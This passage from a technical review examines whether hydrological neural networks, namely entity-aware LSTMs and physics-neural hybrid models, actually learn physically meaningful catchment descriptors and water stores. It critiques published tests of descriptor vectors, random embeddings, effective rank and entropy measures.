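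*HydroTuring* (2026), a set of 37 physical tests for hydrological models, includes one in which snow falls as rain instead. A publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM failed this test because its total runoff changed by 8.4% of the rain, above the 5% limit. It also failed every other test with weather outside its training range. It passed several simpler tests, including one with a constant 2.5 mm of rain per day, in which its runoff settled at 0.63 mm per day. The remaining 1.87 mm might have evaporated, but the model outputs neither evaporation nor storage, so its water balance cannot be checked. Missing outputs like these left 24 of the 37 tests without a verdict.

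## Vectors that describe river catchments and wells

A network that models hundreds of rivers must distinguish between them, because the same storm can cause a flood on thin mountain soil and barely raise a river fed by deep sand. Hydrologists therefore give the network a descriptor vector for each site, a fixed list of numbers that it receives along with each day's weather. The numbers are usually static attributes such as elevation, soil type and forest cover. Hydrologists call such a network entity-aware, where an entity is one catchment or one groundwater well. The term implies that the network should use the attributes in a physically meaningful way, so that it treats similar sites alike and can predict flow at a site with no flow record.

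The usual method is to append the vector to each day's weather. The forget gate of an LSTM then becomes

f_t = σ(Wx_t + Uh_{t−1} + Vs + b),

where x_t is the day's weather, h_{t−1} is the previous day's output, s is the descriptor vector, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. All sites share the weights W, U, V and b. Since s never changes at a given site, Vs + b is a constant, and each site has its own offset in each gate. With the other terms at zero, an offset of 3 makes a memory cell keep 95% of its value each day, so half remains after two weeks. With an offset of 2 the cell keeps 88%, and half is gone in five or six days. The descriptor can therefore give one river a longer memory than another.

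### An embedding of 531 rivers

It is hard to see what a network does with attributes that arrive mixed with the weather. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, designed an LSTM that is easier to inspect. In their entity-aware LSTM, the attributes alone set the input gate, which stays the same every day:

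i = σ(W_i s + b_i).

The gate turns 27 attributes of a catchment into 256 values between 0 and 1, one for each memory cell. A value near 0 keeps new information out of that cell for that catchment, so different catchments can use different cells. The researchers treated the 256 values as an embedding of the catchment and expected similar catchments to have similar embeddings.

The network was trained on nine years of data from 531 catchments in the United States and tested on ten earlier years at the same catchments. The median NSE was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for a standard LSTM with the attributes appended and 0.59 for one without attributes.

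Kratzert and colleagues sorted the catchments into clusters by their embeddings, using k-means, a method that groups nearby points. The clusters formed coherent regions on a map, although the network had not received latitude or longitude. They then measured how much of the variation the clusters explained in 13 flow signatures, such as mean annual flow and the share of baseflow. Clusters based on the embedding explained about as much as clusters based on the raw attributes, or more, for every signature except the date by which half the year's flow has passed. They concluded that the learned similarity between catchments corresponds well with hydrological understanding.

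The comparison with raw attributes matters most here, because clusters that only follow climate would account for much of the variation in mean flow. Mean precipitation and aridity affected the network's predictions more than any other attributes. The embedding is a fixed function of the attributes, so it cannot contain anything about a catchment that the attributes lack. Training can only change how much each attribute counts toward the distance between two sites. That distance is somewhat arbitrary, since k-means gives all 256 gate values equal weight, including those of cells that barely affect the predicted flow.

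To test whether the network was simply remembering each basin, the researchers added random noise to the attributes after training and measured the accuracy again. The median NSE fell gradually, from 0.71 without noise to 0.48 when the noise varied as much as the attributes. They took the gradual decline as a sign that the network had learned a smooth relation between attributes and flow.

The performance of a network that had memorized the sites could decline just as gradually. With 27 standardized attributes, the root-mean-square distance between two catchments is √(2 × 27), or about 7.3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a catchment by about 0.5, which will usually leave it closest to its original position. The gate also changes smoothly with its inputs, whatever they represent. Because all 531 catchments were in the training set, the test could not show whether the relation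 holds elsewhere.

### Replacing the attributes

A more direct check is to replace the attributes with numbers that describe nothing measured at the site. In *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information*, Shalev, El-Yaniv and colleagues (2019) gave each of 528 US catchments a vector of 20 numbers and let training set the values. The median NSE in years not used for training was 0.73, whether the network used the vectors, the 27 attributes or both. The researchers suggested that nine years of daily weather and flow may be enough for the network to infer the information the attributes would have provided.

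They left the interpretation of the 20 numbers to future work and proposed predicting altitude or soil type from them. Examining single coordinates would be a poor way to find such properties because, as the first section showed, a linear layer can absorb any invertible mixing of its inputs. A coordinate that tracked altitude could therefore be mixed with the other 19 without worsening the fit.

The values in a catchment's vector need not be learned. Li, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *Regionalization in a Global Hydrologic Deep Learning Model*, gave each catchment a fixed vector of random values. At catchments with flow records, the network predicted about as well with these vectors as with real physical descriptors. The result held across several types of network and amounts of training data.

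Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, carried out a similar test on weekly water levels in 108 German groundwater wells, and added wells that the network had never seen. They compared four kinds of input:

- 18 environmental features of each site, covering rock, soil, terrain, land cover and climate
- nine statistics calculated from the well's own past water levels
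- nine or 18 random integers between 0 and 9
- no descriptors at all, only the weather

At wells in the training set, the mean NSE over the test years was 0.82 whether the descriptors were environmental features or water-level statistics. Random integers used as descriptors did almost as well. Without descriptors, the network did much worse because it could only learn an average response to the weather. At one well, the network without descriptors had an NSE of 0.17, while every version with them scored above 0.8.

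At held-out wells, the mean NSE fell to 0.68 with environmental features and 0.69 with water-level statistics, and random integers again gave nearly the same result. The network without descriptors did best, performing as well as it had at familiar wells. The real features therefore did not help this network generalize to new wells, and may have made its predictions worse. The researchers concluded that it used the features only as unique identifiers.

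They suspect that their data set was too small, and the sample counts support this. The training set held 160,415 weekly samples, but only 108 values of each environmental feature. A linear fit of any property of the wells to 18 unrelated features would reach an R² of about 0.17 by chance (18/107, using the formula p/(n − 1) from the first section).

### Why a name is enough

When a site is in the training set, the network learns how that site behaves from its flow record, so the descriptor only has to identify the site. Any set of numbers can do that if no two sites share the same one. For 108 wells with nine random digits each, the chance that at least two wells share the same digits is about six in a million.

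The gate offsets show how this works. Suppose that river A needs an offset of 3, river B needs an offset of 2, and a random draw has given them the labels 1 and 6. The rule

offset = 3.2 − 0.2 × label

gives both rivers exactly the right memory. If the labels were instead the percentage of clay in the soil, the same rule would fit equally well. Training on A and B cannot distinguish between a real effect of clay and a lucky numbering.

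The difference appears at a third river with the label 4, where the rule gives an offset of 2.4. That value is meaningless if the label is random, but it may be about right if the label is the clay content, provided that clay controls how fast such rivers drain and that two rivers were enough to learn the relationship.

Longer vectors make this kind of memorization easier. With 530 random numbers per site, a single linear layer can almost always fit any set of offsets for 531 catchments. Shorter vectors limit the offsets that layer can produce, but later layers can still treat each site differently. Memorization may be why Li and colleagues found that high-dimensional vectors helped at sites with flow records when the physical descriptors were uncertain or insufficient.

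A network can therefore score well in other years at the same sites without having learned anything general about soil or forest. Similarly, an embedding calculated from the attributes may group wet mountain catchments together because they respond alike, or because their attributes were already similar before training.

### Held-out rivers in the United States

The groundwater study had few wells and processed the descriptors in a separate branch of the network, a design that its lead author later called suboptimal. *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* (Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz, 2025) repeated the comparison under better conditions, using the same 531 US catchments as Kratzert's team and a standard LSTM with 256 memory cells. Every version of the model received 15 daily weather series (five variables, each from three data sets).

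One version also received the 27 catchment attributes. Another received 30 weather statistics, the mean and standard deviation of each of the 15 series, which add no outside information. The last received no descriptors. The researchers trained each version with five random seeds and tested it in two ways. In the easier test, all 531 catchments were in the training set and only the years were new. In the harder test, they split the catchments into five groups, trained on four and predicted the fifth, repeating this until every catchment had been held out once.

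In both tests, the network did best with the attributes, slightly worse with the weather statistics, and worst without descriptors. At familiar catchments, the version with attributes matched the best earlier benchmark, which had a median NSE of 0.797 under the same scoring method. At held-out catchments, the three versions had median NSEs between 0.639 and 0.690. The version without descriptors scored about the same in both tests, so the attributes raised the median NSE by very roughly 0.16 at familiar catchments and 0.05 at held-out ones. About two-thirds of their benefit disappeared when the network could no longer use them to identify a catchment from its training data.

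The weather statistics did well partly because they contain some of the same information as the attributes. Mean precipitation and aridity can be estimated from the weather series, and vegetation and elevation vary with climate. Heudorfer and colleagues measured this overlap and found that the statistics share a fair amount of information with the climatic, topographic and vegetation attributes.

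The researchers describe the small gap between attributes and weather statistics as statistically significant, with p-values as low as 10⁻²⁵⁰. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equal.) These values overstate the evidence. The researchers resampled each catchment's scores 100 times, and the p-values match a test that treats all 53,100 resampled scores as independent. In one comparison between attributes and weather statistics, the two distributions of scores were 0.048 apart, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵³. The distance between their network and the earlier benchmark was almost the same, 0.047, but the p-value was 0.599. If the sample size were the 531 catchments, the first comparison would not be significant either, although a test that paired scores by catchment might detect a difference.

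### Halving the forest

The same researchers also changed some catchment attributes to see whether the predicted flow would respond as a real river's does. Field experiments show that rivers carry more water after people clear the forest around them, since trees return much of the rain to the air. The researchers chose 63 catchments where this response was especially likely. Using the network trained for the held-out test, without retraining it, they halved the forest fraction and reduced two measures of leaf cover by 18%.

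Averaged over all five seeds, the predicted flow rose by a statistically significant 6.9%, but it fell in 43% of the catchments. A fall is possible in theory, but according to the review of field studies that the researchers relied on, nobody has observed one. Only two of the seeds showed a significant rise on their own. The researchers also expected such drastic clearing to change the flow much more than it did.

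The change was in the right direction in about 36 of the 63 catchments. Tossing a coin for each catchment would do at least that well about one time in six. The evidence for a learned forest effect therefore comes from the average rise, not the count of catchments.

The weak response is understandable because forest cover in the training data differs between catchments but never changes within one. The network could learn how forested catchments, which tend to have wetter climates, differ from bare ones, but it had no examples of a catchment being cleared. The altered inputs, with half the usual forest but the same climate and soil, may also have been unlike any real catchment.

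Heudorfer and colleagues argue that the small advantage at held-out catchments and the average rise in the forest test indicate "at least some degree" of entity awareness. They think that at catchments in the training data, the network mostly uses the attributes as identifiers. They suggest that the available catchments may be too few or too unrepresentative, or that current networks may lack a good way to decode the attributes. They still recommend supplying all the attributes, because doing so gave the best predictions in both tests.

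### Which descriptors help at new sites

Comparing real descriptors with random ones can show how much the real ones contribute at new sites. Degenne, Bourgin and colleagues made this comparison for 3,044 catchments in eight countries in *Testing the Temporal and Spatial Transferability of a Water Balance Model* (2026). Their model predicts annual flow with a simple equation, and a neural network calculates the equation's four parameters from 26 descriptors of climate, land cover, geology and catchment size. Three parameters set how flow responds to unusual years, for example how many extra millimetres of flow result from an extra millimetre of rain. The fourth corrects an estimate of the long-term mean flow.

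When Degenne and colleagues replaced the descriptors with random numbers, accuracy fell only slightly in other years at the same catchments. It fell sharply at held-out catchments, where the four parameters became nearly the same everywhere. One would expect this because random numbers give the network no information about a new catchment, so average parameter values keep the error low. They concluded that the network uses descriptors mainly as identifiers at familiar sites and relies on their physical content at new ones.

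This finding agrees with the random-vector result of Li and colleagues, although the paper contrasts the two. Li's team reported good results with random vectors at catchments with flow records, and the annual model also tolerated random vectors at such catchments.

Even with real descriptors, the error in the long-term mean flow grew markedly at held-out catchments. The three parameters for unusual years worked almost as well at held-out catchments as at training ones, and they stayed within physically plausible ranges although nothing in the training forced them to. A reader could therefore trust the model's estimate of how a new river responds to a wet year more than its estimate of how much water the river usually carries.

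The random-number test does not show why real descriptors help. Random numbers remove physical information but also any clue to a catchment's location, and neighbouring catchments tend to behave alike. In *Better data or better architecture?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compare different descriptors at held-out sites among the 531 US catchments. All the networks in the table received the same 15 weather series, and all were standard LSTMs except the last, which had an extra layer to process the inputs.

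| Descriptors | Median NSE at held-out catchments |
|---|---|
| None | 0.634 |
| Latitude and longitude | 0.664 |
| Satellite reflectance (MODIS) | 0.668 |
| Weather statistics | 0.673 |
| Elevation and catchment area | 0.678 |
| 27 catchment attributes | 0.696 |
| AlphaEarth | 0.705 |
| AlphaEarth, elevation and area, weather statistics, coordinates | 0.718 |
| The same, with an extra layer | 0.721 |

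Latitude and longitude alone gave about half the improvement that the 27 attributes did. Coordinates don't directly affect how water moves through soil, but the network can use them to identify nearby training catchments. If researchers hold out catchments at random, most of those catchments will have neighbours in the training set. An attribute could therefore improve the test results by revealing the region, even if the network has learned its physical role incorrectly. Holding out whole regions would make it harder for an attribute to help in this way.

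AlphaEarth is a set of 64 numbers for each place on land, produced by a network that compresses satellite images and other geographic data. The researchers took the median of each number over the catchment. The resulting vector is also a learned embedding, but the network behind it was trained on far more data than any set of river records contains. It gave the best results when combined with the other descriptors. The NSE was 0.726 against an earlier 0.69 in the abstract, and 0.721 against 0.696 in the results section. Either way, the gain is small, and it was significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level.

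None of the 64 numbers has a physical name, so the researchers needed the conventional attributes to interpret what their networks had learned. They argue for improving those attributes rather than abandoning them. The largest gap is in data on soil and rock, because the existing maps depend heavily on expert judgement and no comparable set of measurements covers the whole country.

### Effective rank

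The same study used a measure called effective rank to look inside the networks. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors really uses. The researchers arranged the values of the 256 memory cells over the test period in a matrix and calculated its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the spread of the data along each independent direction. They divided each by the total, p_i = σ_i/Σσ_j, and computed

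erank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal spread, and about 1.2 when one direction has 97% of the total spread and the other three have 1% each.

The memory cells had an effective rank of 108 out of a possible 256 with the 27 attributes, and 114 with either of the two richer sets of satellite-based descriptors. The rank of the cells' output, which passes through another gate, fell from 133 to between 125 and 128. Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards storing information in memory, and conclude that the better predictions came from a better internal representation of the catchments.

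That conclusion goes further than effective rank can support. Effective rank counts directions without identifying what varies along them, and random noise would score higher than a few well-defined water stores. The interpretation also depends on the network without descriptors, whose rank the paper reports inconsistently. The paper gives this network the lowest effective rank in one sentence, but says in the next paragraph that every network with descriptors had a lower rank. If the second statement is right, the network without descriptors had the highest rank and the worst predictions.

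The researchers also compared each catchment's effective rank with its attributes. Effective rank was lower in high mountains and dry places, and higher where vegetation was dense. They took the low rank in mountains to mean that mountain catchments are simpler for the network to represent. They suggested that dry catchments had low rank because their data were not informative enough, and rejected the simplicity explanation there because networks are known to predict dry catchments poorly. Both explanations are plausible, but effective rank cannot show which one applies.

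### Descriptors inferred from records

Researchers can also calculate the descriptors with a separate encoder. In a common design, the encoder compresses years of weather and flow at a site into a short vector, and a decoder reconstructs the flow from the weather and that vector. Since the decoder already has the weather, the vector is most useful if it describes how the catchment turns weather into flow. Botterill and McMillan (2023) used an encoder and decoder to look for hydrological signatures, and Bassi and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders, a similar design, to look for landscape features, as Talha, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Basin2Vec*.

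A match between the vector and soil or rock maps, which come from other data, would be more informative than a match with a flow signature, such as the share of baseflow. The signature comes from the same flow record as the vector, so the two could correlate even if the vector contained no information about the ground.

Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested how well their encoder predicted catchment characteristics missing from the input, and it did 16% better than a baseline method. This is evidence that weather and flow records contain information about the characteristics. When the true characteristics were unknown, using the inferred ones improved flow prediction by 35% over a standard baseline. However, an encoder that needs a flow record cannot produce a descriptor for a river that has no such record.

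Talha and colleagues designed Basin2Vec to avoid that limitation. Its encoder takes monthly weather maps, maps of the land surface, and a few facts about each catchment, including its area and shape, but no flow data. Training on 9,067 catchments pulls together the vectors for the same catchment in different years, and those for catchments that overlap or lie one inside another. It pushes most other pairs apart, but less strongly when the catchments have similar areas and shapes.

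The researchers checked the vectors in two ways before using them to predict flow. Basin2Vec had the highest effective rank relative to its length of the descriptors compared. (They calculated this rank from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which for centred data are proportional to squared singular values, so the figures are not comparable with those for the memory cells above.) It also placed catchments of similar size and shape closer together than the alternatives did. But size and shape were among its inputs, and the training objective used them to set the distance between catchments. The second check therefore confirms that the training worked, but it does not show that the encoder learned anything new about hydrology.

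The predictions are a more independent test. In later years at catchments seen in training, an LSTM had a median NSE of 0.782 with Basin2Vec descriptors and 0.747 with the 27 attributes. The gap was far larger at held-out catchments, where the scores were 0.460 and 0.071. The 0.071 is surprisingly low, since Heudorfer's team obtained 0.696 at held-out catchments with the same kind of attributes and 0.634 with no descriptors at all. The two studies used different catchments, weather data and training methods, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a weak baseline probably explains much of Basin2Vec's large advantage at held-out catchments.

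Most of that advantage also depended on the supplied facts about each catchment. Removing these facts from the encoder lowered the NSE at held-out catchments from 0.460 to 0.064. Removing the weather maps lowered it only to 0.423, and removing the land-surface maps lowered it to 0.404.

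## Water stores in models that combine physics and a neural network

To find snow or soil water in an ordinary LSTM, researchers have to search its memory after training. Hybrid models appear to make this search unnecessary. They keep the equations of a conventional hydrological model, including its named stores of water, and use a neural network only to supply the parameters. The level of a store called "soil" is then measured in millimetres of water and changes only when water enters or leaves. Each store therefore seems certain to represent the water it is named for, as long as the network does not change how the store works.

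In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) examined whether the network changes it, using the same 669 British catchments as Lees and colleagues.

### How the network controls the stores

The physical model has five stores: snow, soil, fast flow, interflow and baseflow. Rain and meltwater enter the soil, except for any excess above a threshold, which goes to the fast-flow store. Water leaves the soil by evaporating or draining into the interflow and baseflow stores. The last three stores feed the river, and each releases water at a rate equal to its contents divided by a time constant. This time constant is the inverse of the drainage rate in the earlier single-store example.

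The soil store has a capacity s_max and drains according to

outflow = inflow × (s/s_max)^β,

where s is the water it holds. If 10 mm enters a half-full soil and β is 2, then 2.5 mm drains out. If β is 1, 5 mm does.

In the conventional model, β has one value for each catchment. In the hybrid, an LSTM takes the weather and the catchment attributes as input and outputs new values for all eight parameters every day. A sigmoid function keeps each parameter within a range taken from earlier studies. Without these ranges, the network could not learn parameters that gave a working model. Training compares only the predicted river flow, not the levels of the stores, with observations.

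The network cannot create water or send it directly to the river, but it can change how fast each store drains. If it lowers β from 2 to 1 for a day, drainage from a half-full soil doubles, even though the soil is no wetter.

This freedom improved the predictions. The median NSE in the test years was 0.84 for the hybrid and 0.76 for the physical model alone, even though the researchers had calibrated the physical model separately for each catchment. An ordinary LSTM did slightly better than the hybrid, at 0.87.

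Conserving water restricted the hybrid in some catchments. Its NSE was below zero in 44 catchments, compared with 3 for the LSTM, and 37 of the 44 were also the worst catchments for the physical model alone. The researchers suspect errors in the rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM can correct for such errors because it doesn't have to conserve water.

### A single bucket and an implausible structure

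To test how much the hybrid's accuracy depended on sensible physics, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replaced the five stores with two worse designs. The first was a single bucket that loses water to evaporation and releases the rest at a rate of S/k, where S is the water stored and k is the time constant. The second was deliberately implausible and gave storm water no fast route to the river. All rain and meltwater first entered the baseflow store, normally the slowest, then passed through the interflow store and finally the soil.

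| Physical structure | Median NSE, fixed parameters | Median NSE, parameters set daily by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Five stores | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Implausible order | 0.51 | 0.80 |

With the network in control, the bucket predicted flow slightly better than the five-store model. Even the implausible structure beat the five-store model with fixed parameters in 60% of the catchments. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall when they removed most of the hydrology. They concluded that the network can compensate for missing or wrong processes, and they advise against using the accuracy of such hybrids to decide which physical structure is right.

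The bucket succeeded because the network could produce almost any flow by choosing the bucket's time constant, k. Since k could vary between 1 and 500 days, a bucket holding 100 mm could release anything from 0.2 to 100 mm per day. To choose k well, the network had to estimate the flow from the recent weather, as an ordinary LSTM does.

A varying k also makes it harder to know how much water the store holds. Under the rule Q = S/k, a constant k excludes extra water that never drains, because any extra water would add to the flow. A network that can vary k can raise it to offset the extra water. Suppose a river flows at 5 mm per day when the catchment holds 100 mm of drainable water, and at 2.5 mm per day when it holds 50 mm, so that k is 20 days. A model store with 500 mm too much water gives the same flows if the network sets k to 600/5 = 120 days on the first date and 550/2.5 = 220 days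 on the second. The 500-day limit on k would prevent this only when the flow fell below about 1 mm per day.

### Soil moisture from the wrong stores

Accurate flow predictions are weak evidence that the stores are realistic, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also compared the water in the hybrid's soil store with soil moisture from ERA5-Land. They used the layer between 28 and 100 cm because it gave the highest correlations for every model. The median correlation was 0.86, although the hybrid was trained without soil moisture data. The linear probe of Lees and colleagues reached 0.90, but it was fitted to ERA5-Land.

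The sensible hybrid's correlation of 0.86 compares with 0.85 for the soil store in the implausible hybrid and 0.82 for the store in the bucket hybrid. The sensible structure accounts for 74% of the variance, the implausible one for 72% and the bucket for 67%. The researchers say the differences are small because soil moisture depends strongly on precipitation and evapotranspiration, which drive all the models.

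A correlation of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence that the soil store works like soil, because a model with its stores in the wrong order scores almost the same. To support the label, a test has to give clearly different results for the right structure and a wrong one. As with the British probe, the correlation also does not test the amount of water.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues nevertheless defend the five-store hybrid. They argue that a network that can override a bad structure will not necessarily override a good one. Their main evidence is that the hybrid's soil store had a median correlation of 0.96 with that of the physical model alone. They conclude that the network operated the store consistently and that a well-built hybrid can recover variables it was not trained on.

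The correlation of 0.96 between the two models' soil stores is good evidence that the network left the timing of the store largely unchanged. It is weaker evidence about real soil, because both models use the same equations and weather data. Adding the network improved the flow predictions but not the match with soil moisture, since the physical model alone also had a correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land.

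The daily parameters show where the network adjusted the physical model. In one catchment, the soil capacity s_max and the exponent β rose and fell with the seasons, so the model held water back in dry periods and released it in wet ones. In another, most of the parameters fluctuated rapidly, and the NSE was 0.90, compared with 0.73 for the physical model alone. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that a perfect physical model would need only constant parameters, so they attribute the rapid changes to the network compensating for missing processes. A capacity that changes from one day to the next is hard to interpret as a property of the soil. The researchers conclude that daily parameters partially compromise the physical interpretation.

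### Measuring the network's compensation with entropy

Several of the same researchers later looked for a way to measure how much the network compensates for errors in the physical model. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) reasoned that the network would hardly need to vary the parameters of a correct physical model, because constant values would be enough, but would have to keep changing those of a wrong one.

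They measured this activity by the differential entropy of the LSTM's hidden state, the vector of numbers that its memory cells output each day. For a vector x with probability density p(x), the entropy is

H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx.

Entropy is low when the values stay close together and high when they spread out. A single variable spread evenly over a range of width 1 has an entropy of 0 nats, and one spread evenly over a range of width 0.1 has an entropy of ln 0.1, or about −2.3 nats. The researchers estimated the entropy from the distances between each day's vector and its nearest neighbours.

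The first test of the measure used artificial rivers, where the true process was known. Their flow was generated from real British weather by one store that releases S^β/k, with β = 1.2, k = 24 and a factor of 0.8 applied to evapotranspiration. Hybrids with different physical structures then learned to predict that flow, and all fitted it almost perfectly.

The hybrid with the true structure recovered all three parameter values and kept them nearly constant. A hybrid with one unnecessary parameter set it to zero and recovered the other three. Hybrids with the wrong drainage rule or a second store reached the same accuracy by changing their parameters over time, and their hidden states had higher entropy.

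These tests are encouraging because the network kept the parameters constant when the physics was right. However, the data had no measurement errors, and one of the model structures was correct. Even then, other solutions with varying parameters could probably have fitted the flow, as in the bucket example. The tests show that ordinary training tends to find the constant solution when one exists, but they do not show that the flow data exclude the others.

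Álvarez Chaves and colleagues compared the three hybrids with an ordinary LSTM on the 671 real British catchments in their data set. All four networks had 64 memory cells. If the physical structure made prediction easier, the hybrids' networks should have had lower entropy than the ordinary LSTM.

| Model | Median entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | −151.2 |
| Hybrid, implausible order | −128.2 |
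| Hybrid, five stores | −113.1 |
| Hybrid, single bucket | −111.0 |

The ordinary LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments, and the five-store hybrid had the lowest in 8 catchments (1.2%). The researchers concluded that the physical structures generally made the task harder and that the hybrids predicted well because the networks compensated for the structures.

The size of these gaps is difficult to interpret because differential entropy depends on scale. Multiplying 64 numbers by a factor a adds 64 ln a to their entropy. The gap of 38 nats between the ordinary LSTM and the five-store hybrid would appear if the hybrid's hidden values followed the same pattern over time but were 1.8 times as large. The next layer could offset the difference by using smaller weights. The researchers chose to compare hidden values partly because they always lie between −1 and 1, but values within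 that range can still differ in scale. The models also differed in accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge, whereas the artificial tests had compared models that fitted equally well.

Low entropy does not mean the physics is right either. The implausible hybrid had lower entropy than the sensible one in most catchments. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave an LSTM the output of each physical model as an extra input. The implausible model's output lowered the entropy in close to 80% of catchments, more often than the sensible models' outputs did.

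### Stores that the network bypasses

The clearest evidence that the stores do not behave as their names suggest comes from a single catchment, number 73014, where Álvarez Chaves and colleagues traced the water through the hybrids. In the implausible hybrid, the level of the baseflow store barely changed, because the network adjusted the store's time constant so that water passed straight through. Any water above the soil store's capacity leaves at once, and the network kept that capacity close to the current level, so new water left the soil store immediately as well. The three stores in series therefore acted almost like a single store with a short delay.

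The network also changed the size of the soil store. The soil in the implausible model could hold 398.6 mm of water with fixed parameters, but an average of 83.5 mm in the hybrid. An ecologist using these two versions of the same equations to estimate how much water the soil can hold would get answers that differ almost fivefold.

The sensible hybrid had a similar problem in this catchment. It did not use its baseflow store and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. The physical model alone predicted the flow well there, and the hybrid's predictions were much the same, so they would not have revealed the change. The level of the baseflow store would have been a wrong estimate of groundwater, even though the model conserved water and all its parameters stayed within their permitted ranges.

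Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore warn against judging hybrids only by correlations between a named store and outside data, because the rule that gave the store its name may no longer apply. They suggest plotting the parameters and store levels over time, as they did for this catchment. This takes more work than computing a correlation, but it can show that the network has bypassed a store.

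Letting fewer parameters vary can limit the problem. When the researchers fixed seven of the eight parameters in the five-store model and let the network control only β, the predictions were only slightly better than with all eight fixed. The entropy was higher than in the full hybrid, which they attribute to the network having to correct every error through one parameter. Fixing more parameters makes it more plausible that the other stores represent the water they are named after, but it removes most of the hybrid's gain in accuracy.

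### Two states or five

If a network can leave a store unused without harming its predictions, the flow record may not contain enough information to determine that store. Wang's study trained separate models for each of 513 US catchments to test how many stores the flow records support. Each mass-conserving unit in its networks is a store of water with gates like those of an LSTM. The gates set what fraction of the water becomes flow, evaporates or stays each day, and the fractions add to 1. The physical structure is therefore part of the network, and no separate LSTM supplies the parameters.

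Wang scored the models by a rescaled version of the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines correlation, variability and bias. A perfect simulation scores 1, and always predicting the mean flow scores 0. For each catchment, a selection procedure picked the best model within a limit on the number of states. A state is one store or one LSTM memory cell. The median test score was 0.83 with one state, 0.89 with up to two and 0.90 with up to five. Raising the limit from two states to five increased the average number of trainable parameters from 36 to 117.

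These scores cover both mass-conserving networks and small LSTMs, which the procedure chose in 312 of the 513 catchments when it could use five states. The LSTMs alone showed the same pattern, with a median of 0.81 for one state, about 0.88 for two and little change after that. The test days were scattered through the same 27 years as the training days, so the scores are probably too high. This should have helped the larger models at least as much as the smaller ones, which strengthens the finding that the larger models were only slightly better.

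How the stores were connected mattered more than adding more stores. In some networks, the gates of one unit could use the water level in another. Mass-conserving networks with this sharing and at most two stores had a median score of 0.87, compared with 0.85 for networks without sharing and with up to five stores.

Wang also compared two ways of arranging a snow store and a soil store. In the conceptual version, the modeller prescribes the water's route, so that snowmelt either enters the soil or bypasses it on the way to the river. In the network version, the two stores work side by side and a final layer combines their outflows. In both versions, the procedure could also select a single store. The two versions led to the same architecture in only 173 catchments (34%).

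The conceptual and network versions used the same number of states in 75% of the catchments, but only two numbers were possible. The conceptual version used two states in 338 catchments and the network version in 437, so they would have agreed in about 61% of the catchments even if their choices were unrelated. The scores improved little beyond two states, which is better evidence for a small number of states.

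Flow records alone probably cannot determine the level of every store in the five-store hybrid. Two states are enough to predict flow about as well as five, so a model with five named stores can divide the water among them in many ways.

### Why units named snow and soil lose their identities

At first, there were strong reasons to interpret the snow unit in Wang's networks as stored snow. The unit divided precipitation into rain and snow by temperature and melted its stored snow in warm weather, and Wang trained it on estimates of the water held in snow in each catchment. Wang then combined it with the soil unit and trained both on river flow alone.

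From then on, nothing in the training rewarded the snow unit for matching snow. If melting snow too early or counting underground water as snow improved the flow predictions, training would push the unit toward those errors. The soil unit could then adjust to compensate, so the combined flow might stay accurate while both stores moved away from the quantities they were named after.

The final layer makes it even harder to treat the stores as the physical quantities they are named after. It takes a weighted average of the outflows from the two units, using learned weights that add up to 1. If the snow unit has a weight of 0.3, a release of 10 mm adds 3 mm to the predicted river flow. The unit conserves water internally, but because of this weighting, a millimetre in its store does not represent a millimetre of snow in the catchment.

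When the soil unit's gates take the snow unit's level as an input, removing 10 mm from the snow store changes how fast the soil drains, even before any snow melts. Wang stresses that this exchange of information is not a transfer of water. Lowering the snow store to calculate the effect of a thinner snowpack could therefore produce a change in flow that would not occur in the real catchment.

There is good evidence that the snow unit helps with predictions for mountain rivers. With the soil unit alone, the median score fell from 0.67 in low catchments to 0.31 in high ones, while with the snow unit alone it rose from 0.67 to 0.86. This comparison is more informative than a correlation with snow because it shows that the form of the store affects prediction where snow is important. The result applies to the snow unit alone, after training on snow data, and does not show what the unit represents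 after joint training on flow.

A snow unit can improve the forecast even in catchments with little snow, where it must often represent something else. The network with both a snow unit and a soil unit was the best choice in 116 of the 153 catchments that Wang classified as not snowy. Wang suggests that the second state helps to represent other routes to the river or other kinds of memory.

Wang concludes that the states are interacting representations constrained by physics, rather than literal stores of snow and soil water. To give them physical names, researchers would also need to train and test the networks on other observations, such as snow, soil moisture, groundwater and evapotranspiration.

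### A single memory cell that follows temperature

A model with only one state seems easier to interpret, since the analyst does not have to choose which cell to label. *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems* (De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a model, HydroLSTM. Its gates receive the weather of up to 256 past days as well as the current day's, which lets one memory cell replace several. For the South Fork of Williams Fork, a snow-fed river in Colorado, HydroLSTM with one cell had a mean KGE of 0.89, which an ordinary LSTM needed eight cells to match.

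The researchers trained 20 copies of the one-cell model for this river from different random starting weights. The memory cell followed no consistent course from one copy to another, although the copies predicted the flow well. De la Fuente and colleagues explain this by the output equation,

h = o × tanh(c),

where h is the output, c is the memory and o is the output gate. An output of 0.4 could be 0.8 × 0.5 or 0.5 × 0.8. Because the gate has access to months of weather, it can make up for many different courses of the memory. The steered bucket has the same ambiguity, since its flow is the product of S and 1/k and the network controls k.

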